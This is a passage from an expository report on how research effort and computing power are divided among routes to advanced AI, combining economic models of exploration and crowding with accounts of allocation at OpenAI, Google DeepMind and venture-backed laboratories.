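| 8 and 2 | 0.598 | 0.150 | 0.658 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.595 | 0.175 | 0.666 | 0.085 | 0.058 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.591 | 0.188 | 0.667 | 0.098 | 0.047 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.581 | 0.194 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.039 |

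The community does best with six teams on A and four on B, even though A is three times as promising. The tenth team on A raises A's chance of success by only 0.0006, while the first team on B raises B's chance by 0.1. Moving the first two teams from A to B adds almost six percentage points to the community's chance of success, and moving the next two adds less than one.

The last two columns show what happens when each team maximizes its own expected reward. Suppose each successful route earns one unit, split equally among the teams on it. When all ten teams are on A, each expects 0.060, and a team that moves to B alone expects 0.100. A second team also gains by moving. A third would expect 0.058 on B against 0.075 on A, so it stays on A. The teams settle with eight on A and two on B, which gives a 65.8% chance of at least one success.

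Kitcher concluded from models like this one that scientists who care only about prizes can serve the community better than scientists who each follow the best evidence, because crowding lowers each scientist's chance of the prize and leads some to try other approaches. In the example, selfish teams achieve most of the gain that a central planner could. But they put only half as many teams on route B as the planner would, because each team on A considers its own share of the prize and ignores how little it adds to A's chances.

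### Which route to try first

Kitcher's community divides its effort once, but a funder may prefer to try approaches in turn and stop when one is good enough. Weitzman solved this problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) for a searcher who faces several closed boxes. The searcher knows the odds for each box in advance. Opening a box costs c and reveals its reward X, and the searcher keeps only the best reward found.

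Weitzman showed that a single number for each box is enough to decide the order. This reservation value, z, is the solution to

c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

The right-hand side is the average amount by which the reward exceeds z, counted as zero when the reward is below z. A searcher who already held a reward of z would be indifferent between stopping and paying to open the box. The best strategy is to open boxes in descending order of z and stop once the best reward found so far exceeds the z of every box still closed.

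The best box to open first may not be the one with the highest expected reward. Suppose two boxes each cost 1 to open. A long shot contains 100 with a probability of 5%, and otherwise nothing. Its reservation value solves 1 = 0.05 × (100 − z), so z = 80. A safer box contains 30 with a probability of 50%, and otherwise nothing, so 1 = 0.5 × (30 − z) and z = 28. The searcher should open the long shot first because its reservation value is higher, even though its expected reward is 5 and the safer box's is 15.

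A searcher who opens the safer box first and finds 30 should still open the long shot, because a 5% chance of gaining another 70 is worth 3.5, well above the fee of 1. Opening the long shot first avoids the second fee whenever the long shot succeeds. The saving is small, since the expected profit is 17.30 with the long shot first and 17.25 with the safer box first. Opening the safer box first and stopping after finding 30 is a bigger mistake, with an expected profit of only 16.00. In practice, continuing to test the long shot after a moderate success matters more than which route comes first.

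Only the upper end of the distribution affects z. A route that usually fails completely ranks as high as one that usually gives a mediocre result if both have the same chance of a large success. This gives some support to routes whose backers promise a higher ceiling. David Silver, for example, argues that learning from experience can produce knowledge that no human has.

If every route leads to the same prize R, long shots lose their advantage. A route that costs c to try and yields R with probability p, and otherwise nothing, has a reservation value of z = R − c/p, so the searcher should start with the route that offers the highest probability of success per unit of cost. Someone who thinks all the routes lead to much the same kind of superintelligence should therefore rank them this way. A route with a modest chance of success and a very low cost may rank above one with a good chance and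 an enormous cost.

Weitzman described the rule as a rough planning guide and listed what it leaves out. In his model, the searcher opens one box at a time, pays the full cost upfront, and learns nothing about one box by opening another. AI funders can pay in stages and withdraw, run several projects at once, and learn about one route from the failure of another. They also have to guess the probabilities that Weitzman's searcher knows.

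### Exploration and exploitation

A team learns the value of a research method slowly, through many noisy results. While it tests an unfamiliar method, it isn't improving the best one it has. Economists and computer scientists study this trade-off as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A player has several machines with unknown average payouts and must decide on each play whether to explore the unfamiliar ones or exploit the one that has paid best so far.

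Suppose one machine always pays 0.5. A second pays 1 every time if it is good and nothing if it is bad, and has a 30% chance of being good. A player with one play left should choose the first, because 0.3 is less than 0.5. Trying the second machine lowers the expected payout of that play by 0.2, but a player who finds that it is good earns an extra 0.5 on every later play. With T plays in total, the expected gain from trying it first is 0.15(T − 1) − 0.2, which is positive when T is 3 or more.

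The value of exploration depends on how much time remains to use the findings. A laboratory whose leaders expect the race to end within two years has good reason to improve its current method. A government or foundation that plans for decades should explore more, even if it agrees with the laboratory about each approach's chances of success.

Exploration also has a free-rider problem. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) describes it as a kind of public good, because whoever tries an inferior option gets the worse result, while the whole group can learn from it. If two players can watch each other's machines, each would rather let the other try the unfamiliar one first. A group of such players can therefore explore too little even when everyone understands the mathematics.

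#### How much to share

Sharing results can end exploration too soon, as Zollman showed in an earlier paper, *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*. He imagines four medical researchers with a familiar treatment and a new one. Their estimates of the probability that the new treatment is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, so only the last two test it. The new treatment is in fact better, but by chance both trials slightly favor the old one, which happens 16% of the time in this example. After they share their results, the most optimistic researcher's estimate falls to 0.46. All four return to the old treatment, so they get no more evidence about the new one and never discover their mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have been 0.56 and she would have kept testing the new treatment.

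Zollman then simulated groups of up to about ten researchers, running each arrangement 10,000 times. Groups whose members all saw each other's results agreed fastest. Groups arranged in a ring, where each researcher saw only two neighbours' results, took much longer but more often settled on the better treatment. Misleading results from an unlucky trial spread slowly enough around the ring for later trials to correct them.

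This advantage depends on the problem being very hard. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2016) reran the simulations with different settings. Zollman had given the old method a success rate of 50% and the new one 50.1%. When they raised the new method's rate to 51%, the ring's advantage for six researchers shrank to about two percentage points, and at 53% and above it was effectively zero. Larger groups and larger trials also weakened it. In easier cases, restricting information only slowed learning, so they argue against recommending the restriction as a general rule.

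AI research has some features of the hard case, since only a few groups can run the largest experiments and each runs few of them. But nobody knows how far apart the routes are, and that setting affects the result most. Reducing sharing is only one way to stop a group from agreeing too early. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many such mechanisms, including people's reluctance to change their habits, work by preserving different solutions for a while. Funding a few teams to continue with an unpopular route, on condition that they publish, would preserve that route without hiding anything from the other groups.

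### Rewards that draw people to the same place

In the ten-team example, self-interest left two teams on the weaker route instead of four. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, show that competition for valuable problems causes this kind of crowding under quite general conditions, even when inventors receive the full social value of their inventions.

One simple model has two researchers and two problems, one worth 3 and the other worth 1. In each of two periods, a lone researcher solves a problem with probability 3/8, and two researchers working on the same problem solve it with probability 1/2. If both start with the more valuable problem, the expected total over the two periods is 2.50. If they start on different problems, it is about 2.55. Splitting up does better because a second researcher adds little to the first one's chances, and both can work on the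 more valuable problem in the second period if it is still unsolved. But a researcher who started with the lesser problem would expect a share of only 0.90, compared with 1.25 for joining the other researcher, so both start with the more valuable problem.

The loss in this case is only about 2%. In a larger model with many problems of unequal value, Hopenhayn and Squintani calculate that the best division of researchers can produce up to about 20% more value than the competitive one. They call this a back-of-the-envelope figure, and it depends on the assumed spread of values. Crowding does more damage in a version where researchers can move after each discovery, because everyone else who was working on the solved problem bears the cost of starting again elsewhere.

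Hopenhayn and Squintani's model applies only partly to the routes to superintelligence, because it covers different problems, each with its own reward, while the routes are different ways of solving roughly the same problem. Their result fits best where routes lead to separate products, such as a robot controller and a writing assistant.

Research is mixed on whether competition leads firms to try different approaches to the same goal. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) finds that a market that rewards only the winner leads too many firms to make the same discovery. By contrast, *The road not taken* (Letina, 2016) finds that stronger competition increases the variety of projects and reduces duplication, while a merger reduces both. The number of competing laboratories is therefore a poor guide to whether they will explore enough approaches.

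Firms may also race towards discoveries that are quick and easy but less valuable, according to *The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017). Patents and prizes may not correct this. A policy that did would need to account for inventions that somebody could have made but didn't, which are hard for governments to observe.

#### Technologies whose time has not come

Timing gives inventors another reason to neglect alternatives. Acemoglu (2012), in *Diversity and Technological Progress*, uses the example of cars. For decades nearly all research went into petrol engines, although people expected a large future market for vehicles that used other forms of energy. An improvement to the petrol engine earned money at once, while an improvement to the electric car would earn money only after the market changed, and by then somebody else would probably have improved on it.

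Acemoglu's basic model has one scientist, two periods and two technologies. Only the current technology can earn money in the first period. In the second, the alternative replaces it with probability p. Before then, other scientists build on the original work with probability v, and if they do, the original scientist earns nothing more. The scientist divides one unit of time between the two technologies, and the chance of improving each rises with the time spent on it, but at a diminishing rate.

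Suppose that the chance of success is proportional to the square root of the time spent, that p and v are both one half, and that each improvement raises quality by a fifth. The scientist then spends about 4% of the time on the alternative. A planner who also counted the value of later improvements would choose 11%. If others are certain to build on the work (v = 1), the scientist spends no time on the alternative, because somebody else will own the best version by the time it sells. The planner's figure rises to 12%, because society benefits from later improvements whoever makes them.

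Both figures are far below half, so the model supports a small, steady investment in technologies that can't yet earn money, rather than equal funding for every route. The market fails to provide that investment. Whole brain emulation is an obvious candidate for it, since a half-finished brain map has few buyers and any later team could use the published data.

According to Acemoglu, part of the remedy may come from the diversity of researchers. Some will work on the alternative even when it pays less, because they have unusual skills or beliefs or dislike popular subjects. Yann LeCun's conviction that language models are a dead end leads him to work on alternatives, which helps diversify research whether or not he is right.

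Klinger and colleagues use work by Acemoglu, by Hopenhayn and Squintani, and by Bryan and Lemus to explain why AI research might narrow. They suggest that commercial and geopolitical races make researchers more short-sighted. This is plausible but remains a hypothesis, because their data cover what people published, not what rewards they expected.

### The assumptions that favour concentration

The case for six teams and four depends heavily on how quickly extra effort stops helping. In the example, each new team removes half of a route's remaining shortfall. If it removed only a tenth, all ten teams would give route A a 39% chance of success, and moving one of them to route B would lower the overall chance to 38%. Concentration is then the better policy. Kitcher's algebra, for two methods that cannot both succeed, gives the general pattern. When the chance of success follows p(1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ),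 the best number of teams on the stronger method is

n = N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂)/2k

where N is the total number of teams, p₁ and p₂ are the two ceilings, and k measures how quickly a method responds to effort. As k falls, the second term grows until n reaches N and everyone should work on the favourite. Much of the disagreement about scaling is a disagreement about k. People who see steady returns from every increase in computing power have a sound reason to keep adding more, and people who think the returns are fading have an equally sound reason to move some of it elsewhere.

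#### Correlated failures

The example also treats the routes as independent, but most of them use large neural networks and the same kinds of chip. Suppose this shared foundation has an 80% chance of being sound, and both routes fail if it isn't. Suppose also that each route's overall chance of success is unchanged, and that the two are independent if the foundation is sound. The chance of at least one success is then a + b − ab/0.8. The best split becomes seven teams on A and three on B, and the gain over putting everyone on A shrinks from almost seven percentage points to four. If the foundation has only a 60% chance of being sound, route A will almost certainly work whenever route B could, so all ten teams should join A.

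When similar approaches tend to fail together, a funder already backing several of them gains more by adding one with a different foundation than by adding another of the same kind, even if the different one is no more likely to succeed. Whole brain emulation and some neurosymbolic work are therefore more valuable as insurance than another neural-network design with the same chance of success.

Kitcher's simplification, that the two methods can never both succeed, has the opposite effect. Route B then works only when A fails. The best split is still six and four, but the chance of success rises to 77.8%. Very few AI routes are likely to exclude each other in this way.

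#### Minimum efficient scale

In the original example, the first team on a route is the most productive. Many projects need a critical mass before they achieve anything, and Kitcher models this with an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. If a route needs all ten teams to reach its ceiling, they should all work on A, because dividing them ruins both attempts.

When the required scale is small, the community should divide its effort but may never start. Suppose each route needs three teams to reach its ceiling. Any split that gives both routes at least three teams has a 68% chance of success, against 60% with everyone on A. Yet under Kitcher's curve, a single team that left A would expect a payoff of about 0.052 on B, less than the 0.060 it already has, so no team moves alone and the community stays on A. If two teams moved together, each would expect 0.074.

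Kitcher noticed that the head of a large laboratory can solve this problem by moving a whole group at once. An investor who gives a new company $1 billion for a neglected route can do the same. If the route needs a large computer before it shows results, small grants to scattered groups may achieve nothing, and the same total might do more good if it went to one group.

#### Knowledge that spills between routes

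Work on one route often helps another. Klinger and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 by combining deep reinforcement learning with older methods of searching through possible moves. Suppose each team also contributes a quarter of a team's worth of progress to the other route, if at least one team is there to use it. The best split is then seven and three, with a 67.5% chance of success, and nine and one is close behind at 67.1%. Without these spillovers, nine and one was almost three percentage points below the best split.

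Spillovers thus favour putting most effort into one route while keeping a small team on another. That team can use the chips, software and techniques that the main route produces, so its route needs less effort of its own, but if nobody works on that route, the knowledge goes unused there. Scherer finds that researchers should do more of the work in sequence when lessons from a finished project help the next one, and that the case for running projects in parallel is stronger when they help each other while still under way.

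#### A race that ends with the first success

The ten-team example measures the chance of at least one success, so a second success adds nothing. If each success had its own value, for instance because one system turned out safer or cheaper than the other, the sensible measure would be the expected number of successes. That number rises from 0.60 with all ten teams on A to 0.78 with a six-four split, a gain more than twice as large as under the first measure.

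Teams also divide differently in a race where only the first successful route receives the prize. Suppose each route is equally likely to be first when both succeed. The second team on B now expects about 0.053 but would expect 0.063 on A, so it moves, and the teams settle at nine on A and one on B instead of eight and two. The chance of at least one success falls to 63.9%. A winner-takes-all prize therefore leads to more concentration than a planner would want, even when the planner gains nothing from a second success.

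The damage is greatest when the routes lead to results of different quality. Weitzman's searcher could find 30 in the safer box and then try for 100 in the other. But if the first success ends the search, a slower approach with a small chance of a better result never gets the time it needs. The losses are larger if the early success also harms people who had no part in the race.

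## How AI laboratories allocate computing power among research projects

The leaders of a frontier laboratory can move people and chips between projects, unlike in Kitcher's model, where scattered teams choose their own methods. Researchers need chips to test almost any idea in AI, so whoever divides the research compute largely decides which methods get a serious trial. Laboratories rarely publish how they divide it, so outsiders rely mostly on interviews with executives, complaints from former employees, and a few totals in financial documents.

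### OpenAI's ranked projects

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, described the company's procedure in *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), an interview on the podcast Core Memory. Every one to two months, he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one, and rank them. At ten minutes per project, this would take 50 hours. They use the ranking to communicate priorities to a research staff of about 500, both in words and through the computing power each project gets. Chen says that saying no is the hardest part of the job and that researchers get very creative in trying to arrange backroom deals for chips.

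By June 2026, Chen was putting more emphasis on a small number of large bets. In Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), he divided OpenAI's research into three main areas: pretraining, reinforcement learning, and post-training combined with alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. Each group contributes about three to five bets to the company's main roadmap, which would make 9 to 15 in all. OpenAI's research leaders assign large blocks of computing power directly to those bets. Managers also get smaller, flexible pools to spend on ideas they believe in or to adjust the leaders' allocations. The roadmap itself changes little, but in each round of allocation the leaders must reconsider whether chips and people are on the most important work.

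The large blocks give a favoured project enough chips at once to show results. The pools let researchers test ideas that no executive has endorsed. Chen says many core parts of the roadmap began this way, when somebody with strong conviction brought evidence that changed the leaders' minds. Ideas are most at risk when they need more computing power than a pool can supply to produce any evidence.

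All three groups work on stages in making a language model, so a researcher who wants to build a world model, or a system that learns only from experience, has no obvious group that would put the idea forward. Chen says each group also looks for new methods that would scale differently from the current ones. But the people who judge those methods often became managers because they did the best research with the existing ones. Chen said in the 2025 interview that experience can lock researchers into one view of how to get good results.

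Chen also thinks that few large new bets remain. He expects models to do more and more of the research, so the bets that matter most are those that pay off before that happens. This short horizon reduces the value of exploration, as in the slot-machine example.

### The decision to pursue reasoning models

Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to work through a long series of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024. Chen's main example of an unpopular bet that succeeded is this project. OpenAI committed to it more than two years before his December 2025 interview, when pretraining and post-training were both working well and colleagues asked why the company should invest in anything else. Chen credits Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, who was then still at OpenAI, with the conviction to start. He says it still took a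 lot of steering to get the whole company behind the idea.

The bet on reasoning models went against opinion inside OpenAI, but it took fairly little computing power to try because it stayed within the main route. A reasoning model starts from a pretrained language model. In its breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI assumed that the final training of the reasoning models took between 1% and 30% as much computing power as their base models. This very wide range is a guess, and it leaves out the earlier experiments. Still, someone who wanted to replace the base model itself would have had to ask for much more computing power before having any results.

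Chen also told this story after it had turned out well. Without a list of the unpopular ideas that OpenAI's leaders rejected in the same years, nobody outside the company can tell whether those leaders have good judgement or got lucky once.

#### The earlier turn to language models

OpenAI had already made a larger switch, from games and robotics to language models. David Luan, who led engineering there for more than two years, recalled in Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3* that when he joined, the company was working hard on Dota, a video game that its agents learned to play through reinforcement learning. OpenAI also had a robotics team, which it disbanded in 2021. Once language models built on the transformer began to produce results, OpenAI concentrated on those. Luan attributes the switch to the fact that an agent learning from scratch has to rediscover everything about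 the world, whereas a model trained on human writing can copy what people already know.

Luan compared a research leader to a "portfolio allocator". He tried to gather people around a few good ideas, moved resources towards whatever was working, and broke up projects that weren't. This approach is efficient when early results are reliable, but when they are noisy, a leader may drop the better project, just as Zollman's imaginary medical researchers gave up on the better treatment after two unlucky trials.

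Reinforcement learning, the neglected method in this case, later returned to use. In the same interview, in March 2024, Luan said that progress would now come from combining language models with the lessons of the reinforcement learning years. Later that year, OpenAI released o1, which does this. A laboratory that abandons a route can therefore recover some of its value later if people who understand it are still available and the method can be added to the main one. Reinforcement learning met both conditions, but whole brain emulation probably wouldn't meet either.

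### What research computing power pays for

Chen said in the 2025 interview that OpenAI puts more computing power into exploration than into "training the actual artifact", meaning the model it releases. This is supported by outside estimates that Denain and Wu (2026) made for Epoch AI in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, which cover the share of three companies' research and development compute that went to final training runs.

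| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, disclosed their total research compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. To find out what the final runs cost, Denain and Wu started from the number of arithmetic operations in each run:

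cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, which is about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ for the Nvidia H800 chips assumed here. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed a run achieves. At 25% utilisation, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs $2.2 million at $2 per chip-hour.

Neither utilisation nor price is public, so Denain and Wu ran 50,000 simulations, mostly with utilisation between 15% and 35% and prices between $1.50 and $3. The run in this example would cost $1.2 million at 35% utilisation and a price of $1.50, and $5.6 million at 15% utilisation and a price of $3. They also matched each company's spending to models released about three months later, because developers pay for training before they release the model.

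MiniMax's share depends heavily on its video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is too low, because MiniMax's other research spending on Hailuo stays in the total. Denain and Wu also put utilisation during reinforcement learning at 5–20% in the main text but 1–10% in the appendix. Using the lower range would raise the estimated cost of the final runs.

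OpenAI's figure is less certain in other ways. It comes from documents OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. Journalists who saw them reported $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, and said the accounts spread the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which would mean OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024 and $5 billion in total. If the $1 billion was the full cost, the total would be $4 billion and the share spent on final runs would rise to 12%.

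The cost of the final runs is also uncertain, mainly because of GPT-4.5. Epoch estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. These ranges imply a cost between about $130 million and nearly $1.2 billion. Even $1.2 billion is less than a quarter of $5 billion, so the finding that final runs take a minority of the money is much more certain than the 9.6% figure.

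#### Why the rest is not all exploration

OpenAI may have used some of the other 90% to improve its existing approach rather than to explore new routes. Before a final run, a laboratory trains smaller models to find out which designs improve most as they grow. It also generates artificial training data, tests individual ideas, and trains some models that it never releases. All of this can contribute to the next language model. Testing a slightly better attention mechanism, for example, is exploration in Chen's sense, because it comes before the released model. In the slot-machine problem it would mostly count as exploitation, because it improves the best machine the company already has.

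Some of the money also pays for time when chips sit idle between experiments, after jobs fail, or while researchers look for errors. Denain and Wu therefore warn that research and development may account for a smaller share of the actual computation than of the spending. The 90% is thus an upper limit on what OpenAI spent on other routes, and the true share could be close to zero.

Experiments also help competitors. A company behind the frontier can copy methods that worked elsewhere and skip much of the testing, so Denain and Wu expected such companies to use a larger share of their computing power on final training runs. MiniMax fits, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude and learning from them. Z.ai doesn't fit, and three companies are too few to establish a pattern. If rivals can copy results this easily, a laboratory has less reason to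 fund the first test of an unfamiliar method.

### Google Brain's market and DeepMind's hierarchy

Until 2023, Google had two AI laboratories that chose projects in nearly opposite ways. Researchers at Google Brain pursued their own interests with little supervision, while those at DeepMind took more direction from their leaders. *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing*, a May 2026 Bloomberg report reprinted in The Star, describes how Brain allocated computing power. Each researcher received credits and used them to buy access to chips at a price that rose and fell with demand. Some pooled their credits and ran jobs on a colleague's share while the colleague was asleep or on holiday.

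Google Brain's internal market for computing power let many small projects go ahead without anyone's approval but made very large ones difficult. According to Luan, who co-led Brain after leaving OpenAI, anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues not to do any work. Google had invented the transformer and owned far more chips than OpenAI. One of the inventors, Noam Shazeer, was already talking about models with a trillion weights. Luan was still at OpenAI while it was training GPT-3, and he woke up every day worried that Google would get there first. He believes it would have done so if it had given Shazeer half its chips.

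Luan has some stake in the story that OpenAI won through focus, but he worked at both companies, and his account fits the problem of critical mass in Kitcher's model. A hierarchy avoids that problem because its leaders can start a large project with one decision, though they can just as easily deny a good idea the computing power it needs. DeepMind started AlphaGo this way, and Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on it, told Bloomberg that he had ample computing power for the project.

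#### After the merger

Google merged the two laboratories in April 2023, under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and concentrated on the Gemini language models. 94040's *Google* quotes an account of the period in which a former senior engineer says "there was no goofing around". Some employees had to coordinate across eight time zones, and researchers had to stop worrying about whose name came first on a paper.

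Google kept a pool of computing power for individual researchers, but former researcher Andrew Dai told Bloomberg that supply is tight whenever the company trains a large model. In 2024, one such run led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and some people abandoned their work as a result. Dai says that researchers who want more chips now tend to choose short-term questions that might improve the next Gemini. Tom McGrath, who left the company in 2023, said that people at the top laboratories generally get chips and promotion if they join the big training run, and may get no chips if they don't.

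Concentrating on Gemini also required Google to choose among ways to improve it. Antonoglou, who worked on Gemini, thought Google was giving too little computing power to post-training, and left in 2024 because he believed reinforcement learning was the next frontier. OpenAI released o1 the same year, which suggests he was right about the method. Dai left to work on visual reasoning after concluding that he wouldn't get enough chips for it at Google. Both founded companies that compete with Google for talent, so they have reason to describe it as a hard place to do original work. Google says it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for balancing the needs of users against long-term research.

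#### Hassabis's equal split

Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind at the time, said on its podcast in December 2025 that about half of the laboratory's effort went into scaling and half into innovation. The following month, he told Kantrowitz in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (2026) that DeepMind could pursue both scaling and "blue sky" ideas "with maximum force".

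Hassabis's statement can't be turned into a figure for how much computing power the other routes received, because "effort" could mean staff, money or computing power, and the three may be divided very differently. Fifty people preparing a Gemini run need tens of thousands of chips, while fifty people with a new idea might need only a few. Hassabis also told Kantrowitz that scaling itself involves innovation, so improvements to the main method could belong in either half. DeepMind was working on more than language models at the time, including video generators and world models, and Hassabis was spending his own time on robotics and smart glasses.

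#### The predicted decline of Gemini

On August 5, 2026, Google announced that Hassabis would no longer run DeepMind day to day, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, took over. Two days later, the research firm SemiAnalysis published *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*. Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) wrote in it that DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory and that its odds of producing a leading model again had "dropped to zero". They blamed "poor compute allocation" and the loss of many reinforcement learning researchers.

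Their main complaint was that Google had sold too many of its chips. They estimated that more than 20% of the AI chips Google would ship between July 2026 and the end of 2027 would go directly to Anthropic, a competitor, in addition to the chips Anthropic rents. The dispute is about how much computing power DeepMind gets. A laboratory could lose chips to paying customers without changing how it divides the rest among its technical paths.

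Stratechery's *Nvidia's Risky Business* attributes Google's lag in coding to its choice of route. Hassabis believed in world models, in this view, and his researchers had priorities other than text and code. He might be right about world models, but Google had run out of patience. If so, DeepMind fell behind in one area because it was exploring another, as often happens with exploration. However, this explanation is an outside analyst's inference and would be hard to test without DeepMind's internal budgets.

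The prediction that DeepMind was finished soon proved wrong. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the first Gemini 4 model equalled OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a broad index of AI ability on September 30. Four weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Google's next large model first in the world, less than three months after Kan and colleagues had put the odds at zero. But by November 18, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Google's best model was third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

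These results don't show that the old allocation was sound. Google changed DeepMind's leadership before it released Gemini 4, and outsiders can't tell how much of the work came earlier. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that AI systems helping to build their successors were a major factor in the gains. The index also measures what language models can do now, so it is little help in judging whether the money for world models was well spent.

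### The dispute between Tworek and Chen

Jerry Tworek led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, which was a bold bet, and left after seven years because he couldn't get support for another one. He announced his departure in January 2026 and said in Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* that he had found it hard to keep doing high-risk research there. An episode summary by Stellar Moments quotes him as "extremely, extremely sad" that every AI laboratory is pursuing the same approach. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* reports his complaint that the large laboratories are all refining the same transformer technology and that their products barely differ.

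Tworek wanted to work on continual learning, which he has since pursued at Core Automation, a company he founded. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* (Criddle, 2026), a Financial Times article, reports that OpenAI's leaders rejected his requests for more staff and computing power, and that the dispute ended in a stand-off with Pachocki. Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's particular approach and thought the existing language-model architecture was more promising.

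Criddle spoke to ten current and former OpenAI employees. Researchers at the company apply to senior executives for computing credits, and several people close to it said that those who didn't work on language models often got none, or too little to test their ideas. The teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected, and one person said the company had shut down other projects unrelated to language models over the past year. A former senior employee said that people working outside the company's main priorities felt like second-class citizens.

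Competition gave OpenAI a reason to concentrate its resources. In an interview on December 1, 2025, Chen warned against chasing small updates that put a company ahead for a few weeks, because finding the next major method would matter far more. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models on independent tests. A former employee told Criddle that such races push companies towards what they already do best.

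Chen rejected this description of OpenAI. He told Criddle that long-term, foundational research, including hundreds of projects that researchers proposed themselves, still accounts for "the majority of our compute and investment". He probably meant the research division's computing power, not the whole company's. OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power in 2025 to serve users, so foundational research could have used most of the total only if it took practically everything else, including the final training runs.

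Chen's claim and the complaints can both be true, because they concern different categories of research. Foundational research can include new ways to train language models, as it did with reasoning, so a company could devote most of its research compute to long-term questions and still turn down nearly everyone who wants to replace the language model. Chen didn't say in the reply how much compute went to work outside language models, which was what the employees had complained about.

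The complaints are also imperfect evidence. People who are refused computing power are more likely to leave and talk to journalists than those who get it. With about 300 projects to rank, OpenAI's leaders have to refuse some good ones, and Pachocki had a scientific reason for refusing Tworek. Tworek also knows OpenAI much better than he knows its competitors. DeepMind's world models are evidence against his claim that every laboratory does the same thing, although they would be weaker evidence if Google moved towards text and code, as Stratechery suggests it might.

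Work outside language models probably lost ground at OpenAI during 2025, since several people described the same pattern and it fits the company's public priorities. Their testimony can't establish how much computing power those projects lost or whether they deserved to keep it. Stock-market filings won't reveal the amount if they give only a total for research compute, as those of MiniMax and Z.ai did. To show it, a laboratory would have to publish, for several years in a row, the share of research compute that goes to projects that neither train nor improve a language model.

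## How venture investors choose which new laboratories to back

Researchers who can't get computing power for an idea inside a large laboratory can leave and ask investors to fund it, as Jerry Tworek did after his dispute with OpenAI. Investors then have to put a price on a company with no product, no revenue and often no published results.

Some venture investors ask for very little before backing a new laboratory. *Billion-Dollar AI Startups With No Products, No Revenues, Eager Investors* (Low, 2026) reproduces a Wall Street Journal article by Kate Clark about Ben Spector, a Stanford doctoral student who approached investors in late 2025 without a conventional pitch deck or any near-term plan to make money. He had an idea for training models on less data and wanted to hire talented young researchers to work on it. In January 2026 his company, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million at a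 valuation of $1.5 billion.

### What investors can judge

The founders' record is the easiest thing for investors to check. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin justify the venture firm Sequoia's investment largely by citing David Silver's work on the game of Go. Self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself, raised AlphaGo's Elo rating by about 800 points before it beat Lee Sedol. A player with an 800-point lead should win about 99 games in 100. Silver later removed human games from the training, and the rating rose from about 3,700 to more than 5,000.

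This is strong evidence that Silver can lead difficult research and that a program can learn Go better without human examples. It is much weaker evidence about science or engineering, where good simulators are rare. Index Ventures, another backer, calls the investment "the ultimate people bet" in *The Superlearner*. The firm also asked Silver about governance, culture and his long-term plans.

A founder's record is also less valuable to investors if the founder leaves. Thinking Machines Lab, co-founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, lost one founder to Meta in October 2025 and two to OpenAI the following January. Large companies were offering some researchers more than $300 million. Dave Munichiello of GV, an investor in Flapping Airplanes, told Clark that he wants to know whether founders will stay for ten years or "have four houses that they need to pay" for.

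The technical thesis is harder to assess, and investors sometimes give it less weight than the founders. Sequoia's David Cahn opens *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, his account of backing the lab, by describing founders so good that investors "want to back them no matter what they are working on". Ashu Garg of Foundation Capital is more sceptical. He expects the vast majority of neolabs to produce something only slightly better than existing models, and he considers such a small improvement commercially worthless.

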